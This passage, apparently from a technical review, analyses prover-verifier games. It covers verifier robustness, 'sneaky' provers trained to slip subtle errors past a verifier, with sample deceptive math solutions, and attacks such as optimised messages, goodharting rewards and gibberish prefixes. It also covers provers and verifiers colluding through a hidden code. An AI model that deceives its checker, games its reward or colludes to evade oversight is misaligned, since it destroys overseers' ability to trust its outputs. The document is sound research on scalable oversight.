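| Erasure channel | Optimised messages | Verifier, instance, prover | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Retrained prover | Verifier, prover, instance | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 |
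| FindThePlus | Optimised messages | Verifier, instance, prover | 1.0 / 0.99 | 1.0 / 0.0 |

The specificity figures appear as "precision" in the paper's tables. The difference hardly matters for the 0.99, because with balanced labels and a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.99 would also mean that the verifier accepted about 1% of the false claims.

The collaborative verifiers failed completely. Collaborative training does nothing to discourage the prover and verifier from using an arbitrary signal as a code for "yes", because the prover has nothing to gain from abusing it. The code works perfectly until the prover has a reason to send it on a false claim. In the erasure channel, any of the 14 empty tokens can serve as the code. In FindThePlus, one possible code is to point a window past the edge of the image, where the verifier sees only padding.

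The baseline shows that a verifier can reach perfect recall with a helpful prover and still have no resistance to a dishonest one. It also shows that the attacks can exploit a glaring weakness, but not that they would find a small one.

The perfect scores on the erasure channel are less informative than they seem. Anil and colleagues kept training until the frozen verifier scored 1.0 on both measures, so the table shows only that training reached this stopping condition. The task also has only one false claim (the input is 0 and the prover says 1), so a verifier that gives a definite answer to each token can only have a specificity of 0 or 1 against the best attack.

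The retrained prover may also have been a weak opponent on FindThePlus. Anil and colleagues found that 500 steps brought the prover close to convergence on the erasure channel, then used the same set-up for FindThePlus, an image task where the prover has much more to learn. Ordinary training gives the prover 15 steps per round, so 500 steps is about 33 rounds' worth.

### What 0.99 is worth when true claims are rare

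Even with a specificity of 0.99, the verifier's precision depends on what share of the claims are true. Given 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims, it accepts all the true ones and 10 false ones, so its precision is about 99%. If only 1% of 10,000 claims are true, it accepts all 100 true claims and 99 of the 9,900 false ones. Its precision is then $100/199$, so about half of the accepted claims are false.

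In general, if $\pi$ is the share of claims that are true, $f$ is the share of false claims that get through, and recall is 1.0, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)f}.$$

With $f=0.01$, precision is 92% if one claim in ten is true and 9% if one in a thousand is. Even rounding matters, because a specificity reported as 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995. When 1% of claims are true, precision ranges from 40% to 67% over that interval.

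The share of true claims could plausibly be low in use, because a prover that gains from every acceptance and loses nothing from a rejection has every reason to make many false claims. Anil and colleagues chose the balanced labels in these experiments for training, and the share of true claims in use could be very different.

### The best checkpoint of the best run

Anil and colleagues also used the attack that produced the 0.99 to choose which verifier to report. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, so they reported the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) at which the frozen verifier did best against optimised messages. They trained from four random seeds and reported the best run.

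This kind of selection can make a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that specificity under attack averages 0.94 across checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 100 independent checkpoints would then score about 0.99. The real effect would be smaller because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. Still, without the average or the spread, readers can't tell how typical the reported verifier is.

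One form of this worry, that a checkpoint scores best because it happens to suit the particular test images, may be minor. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) measured this effect for image classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. The checkpoint that did best on the test images had an error rate of 46.7% under attack. Choosing the checkpoint on separate images gave 46.9%, so reusing the test images introduced little bias.

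That comparison doesn't address the choice of checkpoint by its score against the attack, which seems the more serious problem. A checkpoint can do well against L-BFGS because few false claims have a message that would fool it, or because such messages exist but L-BFGS has trouble finding them. Picking the highest score favours both kinds of checkpoint. To tell them apart, one would have to choose the checkpoint with one attack and test it with another.

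Testing against the retrained prover partly addresses this, but that attack was the easier one to withstand, so withstanding it doesn't show that the verifier can withstand the harder one. A user who trains a verifier once, without running the attack at every checkpoint, should expect a result worse than 0.99.

### Was L-BFGS a strong attack?

In FindThePlus, optimising a message amounts to sliding four windows over an image, and gradient-based methods are often bad at that. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked image classifiers by shifting and rotating the pictures slightly, using the same kind of spatial transformer to obtain gradients. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their classifier was right 92.62% of the time on unaltered pictures. The attacks brought its accuracy down by very different amounts:

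| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| 200 gradient steps | 62.69% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 20.13% |
| Search over a full grid | 2.80% |

Ten random guesses did far more damage than 200 gradient steps. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the classifier's loss against the shift and the angle, they found many low peaks where a gradient method gets stuck. Simple images of handwritten digits produced fewer peaks, but large flat regions had much the same effect.

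Part of the reason is how a spatial transformer reads an image. When a window's sampling point falls between pixels, the transformer takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones (bilinear interpolation). The gradient therefore reflects only the differences between neighbouring pixels, as Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019) point out in *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*. For the FindThePlus verifier, the gradient shows the effect of sliding a window by a fraction of a cell, but not whether there is a more convincing patch three cells away.

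The problem persists in newer networks. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested a system that estimates an aircraft's position from pictures of the runway, and found that a modern gradient attack on camera rotation and contrast often did worse than random sampling.

None of these studies used L-BFGS, which makes better use of gradients than plain gradient steps, and Theau and Ducoffe did not test shifts. The attack on FindThePlus also had a good starting point, since the trained prover was already pointing at a convincing patch. But it may have stopped early. Anil and colleagues note that the search almost always ended well before the limit of 300 steps, because the message or the gradient had become nearly stationary. This would happen at the best possible message, but also at a lower peak or in a flat region. The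 1% of false claims that got through may therefore understate the damage.

FindThePlus is small enough to settle the question. If the final classifier is linear, as the paper describes it, the acceptance score is a sum of separate contributions from the four windows. Write $s_h$ for the position of window $h$ (two numbers), $g_h(x,s_h)$ for its contribution on image $x$, and $c$ for a constant. A message of 32 numbers can normally set all eight shifts independently, so

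$$\max_{\text{message}}\ \text{score}(x)=c+\sum_{h=1}^{4}\max_{s_h} g_h(x,s_h).$$

The attacker's problem in 32 dimensions therefore splits into four searches over a plane. A grid covering 20 by 20 cells in steps of a tenth of a cell has 40,000 positions per window, or 160,000 for the whole verifier, which a computer can try in moments. A grid aligned with the cells would find the exact maximum, because bilinear interpolation divides each contribution into pieces that peak at their corners. This would give the verifier's true worst case on every image tested.

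This shortcut works only if the windows can only shift. Anil and colleagues say that training also succeeds when the windows can rotate, stretch and shear. Each window then has six parameters instead of two, and a grid with 200 values for each parameter would have $6.4\times10^{13}$ settings per window.

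## Language models checking grade-school mathematics

In both toy tasks, the set-up limited how the prover could mislead the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues tested the game without that limit. Their prover writes ordinary text, and the verifier has to learn from examples which texts to accept.

The problems are grade-school word problems with known numerical answers. Some come from a public collection, and ChatGPT generated another 100,000. For each problem $x$, the prover writes a solution $z$ that ends in an answer. A program compares this answer with the known one, and $c(x,z)$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The verifier reads the problem and the solution, but not the known answer, and gives the solution a score $V(x,z)$.

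The verifier is therefore trained to judge whether the final answer is right. A solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning counts as correct, so training pushes the verifier to score it highly. A verifier could be sound in this sense, rejecting every solution with a wrong answer, and still accept bad arguments.

### Two roles and alternating rounds

One language model plays both the helpful and the sneaky role, depending on the prompt. In the sneaky role, it is prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. In the 2021 game, the input determined whether the prover defended a true or a false claim. In this game the role determines that, so the prover can be assigned to defend either a true or a false claim for any problem.

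Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier starts from its initial weights and learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In round 0, the solutions come from the prover before any game training. In later rounds, the provers of all earlier rounds supply a share of them.
2. The prover starts from its initial weights and learns by reinforcement learning to earn more reward from this verifier, whose weights stay fixed.

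The two models train on separate halves of the problems, and only the solutions carry over from one round to the next. A trick that worked in round 1 therefore appears in the next verifier's training data labelled "incorrect", so the prover has to find a new one. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, attributes the verifier's improvement to this.

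The second phase already works as a kind of test of a frozen verifier, because a new prover trains against its fixed weights. But the verifier's training responds only to past provers and does not account for how the next one will adapt. If training converges, the result should resemble a Nash equilibrium more than a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. Kirchner and colleagues claim only that such training can find an approximate local equilibrium.

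The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. If $z^+$ is correct and $z^-$ is incorrect, its loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(V(x,z^+)-V(x,z^-)\bigr)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(x,z)^2\bigr],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

(The published formula lacks the minus sign, without which training would push correct solutions' scores below those of incorrect ones.) The first term is 0.31 if the correct solution scores 1 higher than the incorrect one, 0.69 if they tie, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

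This term depends only on the difference between two scores, and the second term keeps the scores centred on zero. Neither sets a threshold for acceptance. Completeness and soundness concern decisions to accept or reject. This verifier produces a ranking instead, so the study has no direct counterpart to the specificity figures from the toy tasks.

### Three rewards for the prover

Call a solution role-aligned if it is correct and the prover is in the helpful role, or incorrect and the prover is in the sneaky role. Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the average score of a batch of solutions written to the same problem in the same role. Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. The main one, signed relative convincingness (SRC), is

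$$R_{\mathrm{SRC}}=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution is role-aligned,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it is not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

Correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) puts the role first:

$$R_{\mathrm{CGC}}=\begin{cases}V & \text{if the solution is role-aligned,}\\ -2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The last reward is $R=V$, regardless of role. The paper calls this "goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

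To see how these differ, suppose the batch average is zero, so that $V'=V$:

| Solution | SRC | CGC | Goodharting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-aligned, score 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Role-aligned, score −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Not role-aligned, score 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Not role-aligned, score −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

The most important comparison is in the middle two rows, where a sneaky prover gives either an unconvincing wrong solution or a mildly convincing right one. SRC scores the convincing solution higher (−0.5 against −1), while CGC scores the wrong one higher (−0.5 against −2). A sneaky prover trained with CGC can therefore gain a lot from a wrong answer written in any style, while SRC keeps it close to texts that the verifier already rates as convincing.

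### A theorem for unlimited verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues also prove a version of the 2021 theorem for their game. In it, the verifier's output $v(x,z)$ lies between 0 and 1, and its loss is an ordinary classification loss averaged over helpful and sneaky solutions. The prover's reward must meet two conditions:

- Any role-aligned solution earns more than any other solution, whatever their scores.
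- Among role-aligned solutions, a higher score earns more.

A prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Under these assumptions, a verifier $v^*$ and a helpful prover $h^*$ belong to a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if, for every problem $x$, $h^*(x)$ is correct, $v^*(x,h^*(x))=1$, and $v^*(x,z)=0$ for every incorrect solution $z$.

Separating the helpful and sneaky roles fixes one gap in the 2021 theorem, where a perfectly sound verifier could leave the prover with no incentive to support its true claims. The helpful role has its own reward, which doesn't depend on how badly the sneaky role does.

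But the theorem allows the verifier to be any function of a problem and a solution, including the perfect correctness test $c(x,z)$. A verifier that computes $c$ works out the right answer, compares it with the last line of the solution, and ignores the rest. It has the zero loss that the proof relies on. So the theorem covers verifiers that could solve the problem without a prover, but not the case that motivates the game, in which the verifier is too weak to do so.

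The equivalence can fail for a limited verifier. Suppose it can check whether the arithmetic in a solution is right, but not whether the equations match the story in the problem. Every problem has a wrong solution with faultless arithmetic. If $m$ is the highest acceptance probability that the verifier gives to either kind of text (good or bad arithmetic), both roles will write the kind that earns $m$, and with log loss the verifier's loss is

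$$-\tfrac12\log m-\tfrac12\log(1-m).$$

This is lowest at $m=\tfrac12$. The game has an equilibrium in which the verifier accepts every sneaky solution half the time. The example is plausible, since one of the late sneaky solutions that Kirchner and colleagues print contains this sort of flaw.

They acknowledge that language models don't match the theorem's assumptions, because the models are random and can't represent every function. The SRC reward also breaks the first condition, as the middle rows of the table show. Learning theory offers a more modest target for limited verifiers. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* defines this target as a verifier that, on most problems drawn from a distribution, accepts no faulty reasoning trace while still accepting some correct ones. The paper proves upper and lower bounds for learning such a verifier, but it doesn't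 show that playing a game produces one.

### Attacks by separately trained provers

Within each round, the sneaky role's wrong solutions eventually scored as high as the helpful role's right ones, and this took longer in later rounds. The verifier might have become more robust, or the two roles might have interfered with each other's training because they shared weights. To tell these explanations apart, Kirchner and colleagues trained new, purely sneaky provers to attack the frozen verifiers from five rounds, using each of the three rewards in turn.

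| Attacker's reward | The attack succeeds when |
|---|---|
| SRC or CGC | 95% of its solutions are incorrect, and these score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round |
| Goodharting | Fewer than 20% of its solutions are correct |

The attackers generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. After round 0, verifiers with one hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute withstood all 8,000 steps, but the SRC and goodharting attackers could still exploit those with one thousandth until round 4.

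The kind of attack that succeeded changed between rounds. In one problem, John takes three exams in three hours, spending 45 minutes on the first and twice as long on the second. The question is how long he has for the third, and the answer is 45 minutes. A sneaky solution from round 0 adds 45 and 90 to get 110, multiplies 3 by 60 to get 150, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. In a problem from round 3, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky solution's only error is dividing 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

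GPT-4's ratings of short passages fit this pattern. In later rounds, the worst passage in a sneaky solution still got a very low rating, but the average rating rose, so the errors had become more localised. The verifier could evidently still miss gross errors in round 3, though, because it gave a high score to a solution stating that November has 11 days and that 28 − 11 = 14.

These criteria make the verifiers look safer than a test of soundness would. Suppose correct helpful solutions score 2, and an attacker's wrong solutions score −2 on nine problems in ten and 2 on the tenth. The attacker's average is −1.6, so the attack counts as a failure, although the verifier can't tell right from wrong on a tenth of the problems. Likewise, a goodharting attacker that ends up with 60% correct solutions and 40% convincing wrong ones counts as a failure under the 20% criterion. "Not beaten within 8,000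 steps" therefore means that no attacker fooled the verifier consistently, and it sets no upper limit on how many false answers the verifier could accept.

The number of steps also depends on the learning algorithm, its settings and the attacker's starting point. An attacker that began from an already deceptive model might need far fewer steps.

The attackers had no access to the verifier's gradients, and a penalty discouraged them from straying far from the initial model's way of writing. Stranger messages that fool the verifier may be much easier to find. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that simple tricks, such as misleading prefixes and gibberish, fooled a trained 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics verifier 18.8% of the time on average. That verifier had not been trained in a prover-verifier game, so the figure doesn't transfer, but it does show a kind of attack that the experiments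 here didn't test.

A false answer can also pass the verifier even if the prover was never trained to deceive. *On Learning Verifiers* points out that when the verifier rejects a step, a reasoner will naturally try others until one passes. If each wrong attempt has an independent 2% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 50 passes is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.

Kirchner and colleagues measured how accurate the verifiers remain under selection. They took $n$ solutions by the helpful prover, half of them correct, and checked whether the solution the verifier scored highest was correct. They used up to 2,560 samples per problem. When $n$ is large, this amounts to searching for the most convincing error among many. Verifiers from later rounds did better. This is the study's closest test to message optimisation, but the errors were accidental, made by a prover trained to give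 correct solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether robustness to one attack carries over to others. They repeated the whole training with the goodharting reward and no roles, collecting each prover's right and wrong solutions for the next verifier. The verifiers generally became harder for goodharting provers to beat, but they became more robust to the SRC and CGC attackers only in some cases.

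### Verifiers that are too small or too large

The main results held for verifiers with between one thousandth and about one sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the provers degenerated. One prover answered "385 dollars" when asked how old a girl's father is, after writing repeatedly about defining "useful concepts" and "useful notations".

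When the verifier was as large as the prover, the provers became strong, but their solutions were hard to follow and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover so similar to its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes. They also admit that the settings may have been wrong for these sizes, because they had tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only on a verifier with one thousandth of the prover's compute and reused it for the others.

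If the effect is real, it complicates the usual advice to make the verifier as strong as possible. A large verifier might start out more accurate but gain less from the game. The experiments don't show how large the verifier can be, between one sixtieth of the prover's size and equal size, before the gain disappears.

### When style gives the role away

After round 0, most of the correct solutions in the verifier's training data come from the helpful role and most of the incorrect ones from the sneaky role. The verifier can therefore use any difference in style between the roles to predict whether a solution is correct.

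To track this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a new role-guessing network, like the one described earlier, for every 400 steps of prover training. AUC fell from near 1 to near 0.5 with the SRC reward, but the roles remained easy to separate in every round with the CGC reward.

CGC also gave worse results as a training reward. The number of steps the sneaky role needed to catch up fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5. The sneaky prover's accuracy dropped quickly while its scores rose slowly, as expected from a reward that prioritises being wrong over being convincing. Kirchner and colleagues think that the roles quickly adopted distinct styles and that the verifier then learned those styles.

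This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The two rewards differ in more than separability, and CGC might have worked with better settings or more rounds. A direct test would be to rewrite both roles' solutions in a uniform style before training the verifier on them. An AUC of 0.5 is only partly reassuring, because it means that a very small network could not tell the two roles' solutions apart. The verifier is much larger and might rely on a subtler difference.

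### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues wanted a prover whose solutions people can check, and used the small verifier to stand in for a human reader. In their main study, 75 contractors judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The study produced 15,983 judgements. The researchers left out four contractors whose results were indistinguishable from guessing. They also left out problems for which a prover's 128 sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round, so the results cover only problems that the prover sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

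For comparison, the researchers trained another prover on correctness alone. Its accuracy rose sharply, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible. Contractors judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than the initial model's, making nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI. With the helpful prover's solutions, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they did as well as on the initial model's solutions.

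The initial model was a demanding benchmark because it had learned from human-written derivations. But the contractors read solutions from a prover trained to convince a small verifier, not the contractors themselves, so the study gives little evidence of how well human verifiers would resist a prover optimised to persuade them.

Kirchner and colleagues also state in the abstract that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. This claim rests on an earlier pilot, which they call potentially flawed. Its ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so any trend across rounds could be due to practice or fatigue rather than the prover's training. Practice could also have hidden a fall in accuracy. The finding that goodharting training did not significantly improve human accuracy comes from the same pilot.

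When trained for legibility, the helpful prover achieved about half the accuracy gain of training on correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". A later paper puts the accuracies at 60% with legibility training and 80% without it, which would put the initial model near 40%. Some of the loss may be avoidable. The prover's two roles share weights, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The prover must also use a single text both to work out the answer and to justify it.

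### Separating the solving from the explaining

In the later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee split these two jobs. They first train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a new solution. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue for a different one. The verifier sees only the problem and the rewritten solution.

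Their theorem states that a translator and a verifier are in a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when the translator is always faithful and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect solution. This theorem has the same gap as the OpenAI theorem.

The training reward differs from the theorem in one respect. In the theorem, a faithful translator gains by convincing the verifier even when the solver is wrong. In training, Kim and Lee reverse the sign of the score when the solver is wrong, so among above-average solutions, a more convincing defence of a wrong answer receives a lower reward. A below-average one receives a flat −2, which is lower still.

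They used a 7-billion-parameter model (Llama-2-7b-chat) for the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter one (Qwen2-1.5B) for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the results were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary game, reproduced | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy had to be close to the solver's. Kim and Lee ran no human study to test whether its solutions became easier to check. They observe that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but one printed example suggests that shorter solutions aren't always easier to check. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. In the last round, the faithful translator writes down 42 and then 126, and gives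 the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes down the same two numbers and gives the answer 126, so the steps hardly help a reader choose between the two answers.

The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because the translator starts from a solution that has already been worked out, while the ordinary game's prover has to write its checkable solution without thinking first. Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of the tax.

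Their version of the ordinary game is a partial replication of the OpenAI study. It uses different models and prompts, a different reinforcement learning algorithm and an ordinary classification loss, and it tells the sneaky prover the right answer. As in the OpenAI study, the helpful prover's accuracy drops late in a round. Training stopped in round 4, after the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores in eight passes through the data. This fits the claim that verifiers trained this way become more robust, although the helpful prover was solving fewer than a quarter of the problems.

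Kim and Lee did not run a separate attack on the final verifier of the decoupled game. The verifier's weights are fixed while the translators train, and the only evidence of robustness they report is that the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing errors in round 2 than in round 1. This evidence comes from the training process itself, in which both roles share a translator. OpenAI trained its attackers separately to remove that confound.

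### From whole solutions to single steps

Zhang and colleagues observe that machine learning has used prover-verifier games mainly for training. Most recent work on mathematical reasoning fits this description, using the adversary as a source of difficult examples and measuring the verifier's average accuracy on a benchmark.

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the sneaky role to single steps. A sneaky generator rewrites one correct step of a solution so that it becomes wrong, and a critic tries to detect the error. Both start from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Nobody has to label the new steps by hand, because another language model completes the solution several times from each version of the step. The researchers keep the altered step as an error if the original led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never did. The method still needs problems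 with known answers, as the OpenAI study did.

After one round, the critic's average accuracy on ProcessBench, a benchmark of annotated reasoning steps, rose from 70.8% to 76.8%. Training the new critic further on games against the new generator reduced its accuracy to 72.0%. The generator won only 13.2% of these games, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted to a weak opponent. They then had the new generator play the old critic, and the generator won 32.5% of the games. A critic trained on both these games and those from the first round reached 77.7% accuracy.

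According to OpenAI's summary, the training game ends once the sneaky prover can no longer convince the verifier. In this or any similar training run, that could mean that the verifier has become robust, or that the prover has fallen too far behind to find the verifier's remaining weaknesses.

A rising average can also hide a loss of specificity. DeltaBench, another benchmark, contains longer reasoning than the critic saw in training:

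| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Erroneous steps caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 45.9% | 64.0% | 54.9% |
| After round 1 | 68.4% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| After round 2 | 68.2% | 52.8% | 60.5% |

The average rose by almost 6 points, while the share of errors that the critic caught fell by 11 points. On a third benchmark, PRM800K, the critic's share of errors caught rose slightly, from 74.2% before the game to 76.9% after it. Chen and colleagues report the generators' success only against the critics of rounds 0 and 1, so it is unknown how the final critic would perform against a newly trained generator.

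*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a similar contest, in which a generator corrupts correct steps to deceive a model that scores them. *$V_1$* (2026) uses no adversary and trains one model both to write solutions and to compare them. It describes a failure in which the model earns its reward as a verifier by writing empty solutions, which are easy to recognise as wrong. This can happen when both solutions in a training pair may be incorrect, so the paper trains the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

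## Neural interactive proofs: when an equilibrium is not a sound protocol

The 2021 theorems need a perfect rule, and Hammond and Adam-Day object that this requirement confines the game to NP, the problems with short written proofs. They also argue that without such a rule, training on average loss can lead to an equilibrium in which the verifier is unsound. They propose a game in which the verifier can ask questions and both players' losses depend on the worst case instead of the average.

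### Why a small chance of error helps

Suppose a verifier makes random choices but never accepts a false claim, whatever those choices are. A record of one conversation in which it accepted, including the random choices, is a proof of the claim, because anyone can rerun the verifier on the record and no false claim has a record that passes. The problem is therefore in NP, despite the interaction. Deterministic verifiers have the same limit. They either always or never accept a given conversation, so if their soundness error is below 1, it must be 0.

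A verifier that tolerates some error can handle problems for which nobody knows a short written proof. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs (networks of points and lines) are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it picked. If the graphs differ, a powerful prover can always answer correctly, but if they are the same, the shuffled copy matches both and the prover can only guess. After ten rounds, the verifier has a 1/1024 chance of accepting a false claim. The one-message game of 2021 can't run this protocol, which needs both a question from the verifier and an answer from the prover.

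### A sound protocol that is not an equilibrium

In Proposition 7, Hammond and Adam-Day keep the one-message game and its average losses, but allow a randomised verifier and some error. They state that being a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is then neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid, meaning that its completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1.

Their example has four claims, numbered 0 to 3, of which the odd ones are true. The messages are also numbered 0 to 3. The verifier looks only at the message and accepts message 0 with probability 3/8, message 1 always, message 2 with probability 5/8, and message 3 never. The prover has three strategies:

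| Strategy | Claim 0 (false) | Claim 1 (true) | Claim 2 (false) | Claim 3 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity, except on claim 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claim's own number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With the parity strategy, the verifier accepts every true claim. No prover strategy makes it accept a false claim with probability above 5/8, so the protocol is valid. But if each false claim has probability $a$, the prover can reduce its loss from $a\log\frac{64}{9}\approx1.96a$ to $a\log\frac{64}{15}\approx1.45a$ by sending 2 on claim 2. The valid protocol is therefore not an equilibrium.

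This failure is fairly harmless, because the verifier stays sound when the prover switches. An unsound equilibrium would be worse, but the published proof that one can exist contains an error. In the proof's supposed equilibrium, the prover sends each claim's own number, and the verifier accepts message 3 with probability $1-3a$. The prover could instead send 1 on claim 3 and be certain of acceptance, without doing worse on the other claims. The prover is therefore not playing a best response, so the pair is not an equilibrium. The error appears in both the paper's first version and its revision. The game's actual equilibrium is a valid protocol in which the verifier always accepts message 1, accepts messages 0 and 2 half the time, and never accepts message 3.

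### An equilibrium that accepts a false claim 93.5% of the time

A constructed example shows that the conclusion of Proposition 7 is still right. The example has five claims, A to E, and three deterministic rules that ignore the messages, so the prover can't affect the outcome. Rule 1 accepts B, C and E, rule 2 accepts A, C and E, and rule 3 accepts C and D. The last two columns give the probability of acceptance under two mixtures of the rules.

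| Claim | Share of inputs | Rules 1 and 2, mixed evenly | Mixture with the lowest average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (false) | 30% | 50% | 3.2% |
| B (false) | 30% | 50% | 3.2% |
| C (true) | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| D (false) | 1% | 0% | 93.5% |
| E (true) | 1% | 100% | 6.5% |

The even mixture is a valid protocol, because it accepts every true claim and accepts no false claim more than half the time. But it often gets A and B wrong, and these make up 60% of the inputs. Rule 3 gets both right and fails only on the rare claims D and E. Let $r$ be the weight on rule 3. It is best to split the rest evenly between rules 1 and 2, so the average loss is

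$$-0.6\log\frac{1+r}{2}-0.02\log(1-r),$$

which is lowest at $r=0.58/0.62\approx0.935$. At that point it is 0.07, compared with 0.42 for the even mixture. Accuracy is also much higher, at 96% instead of 70%.

Unlike in the earlier example with 100 claims, the verifier here has a valid protocol it could use, but minimising the average loss moves it away from that protocol.

Repetition shows why the 70% verifier is better. If someone runs the even mixture ten times, drawing a new rule each time, and accepts only if every run accepts, true claims always pass and each false claim passes with probability at most 1/1024. Repetition works for any valid protocol, given a suitable threshold for the number of accepting runs, because the verifier accepts every true claim more often than any false one. The mixture with the lowest average loss accepts the false claim D far more often than the true claim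 E, so no threshold would reliably accept E and reject D. The runs must also be independent, which may be unrealistic for human verifiers. Zhang and colleagues list independent rounds among the idealising assumptions of their earlier work on people questioning language models.

### Losses that depend on the worst claim

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore change the losses. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the verifier's highest probability of rejecting any true claim, and $\epsilon_s$ its highest probability of accepting any false one, both with the current prover. The new losses are

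$$L_v=\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s,\qquad L_p=\epsilon_c-\epsilon_s.$$

In the five-claim example, the mixture that did best on average now has a loss of $0.935+0.935=1.87$. The even mixture has the lowest possible loss, 0.5.

These losses also give the prover a reason to support true claims when the verifier is perfectly sound. With the 2021 log loss, such a verifier made the prover's loss infinite whatever the prover did. With these losses, $\epsilon_s$ is zero, and the prover can still lower its loss by reducing $\epsilon_c$.

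The other change is that the prover and verifier take turns sending messages before the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day call this protocol "nip", for neural interactive proof. If the verifier can be any fast algorithm and the prover has unlimited computing power, nip can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

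According to Theorem 8 of "Neural Interactive Proofs", if the problem has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. Here, "approximate" means that the prover may fall short of its best response by up to $1-s$, where $s$ is the lowest value of $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s$ that any valid protocol achieves, and that the verifier's loss must stay below 1 against every such prover.

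Suppose the best protocol has $\epsilon_c=0$ and $\epsilon_s=\tfrac12$, so $s=\tfrac12$. The prover's loss at its best response is $-\tfrac12$. If a prover's loss is higher than this by less than $\tfrac12$, it is still negative, so $\epsilon_c<\epsilon_s\le\tfrac12$ and the two errors still add up to less than 1.

The direction from equilibrium to soundness is therefore close to a restatement. The tolerances set the limit on the verifier's loss at exactly 1, the point at which a protocol stops being valid. Theorem 8 improves on the 2021 result because it needs only a protocol whose errors add up to less than 1, rather than a perfect rule. But that protocol must already be available, as the perfect rule had to be in the 2021 result.

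The converse, that soundness implies equilibrium, needs a qualification. A protocol can be valid even if its prover makes no effort on false claims, and such a prover may fall outside the equilibrium's tolerance. The proof omits this case because it equates the prover's actual success on false claims with the highest success any prover could have. This gap doesn't affect the argument for robustness.

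### Training against the hardest claims

A training run sees a finite sample of claims, while the new losses depend on the worst claim of all. Hammond and Adam-Day give two conditions under which minimising the average loss on a sample also nearly minimises the worst-case loss:

- For every strategy, the worst loss in the sample is close to the worst loss overall.
- The strategy with the lowest average loss on the sample also has nearly the lowest worst-case loss on it.

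The five-claim example meets the first condition once the sample contains all five claims. It fails the second, so more data would not help.

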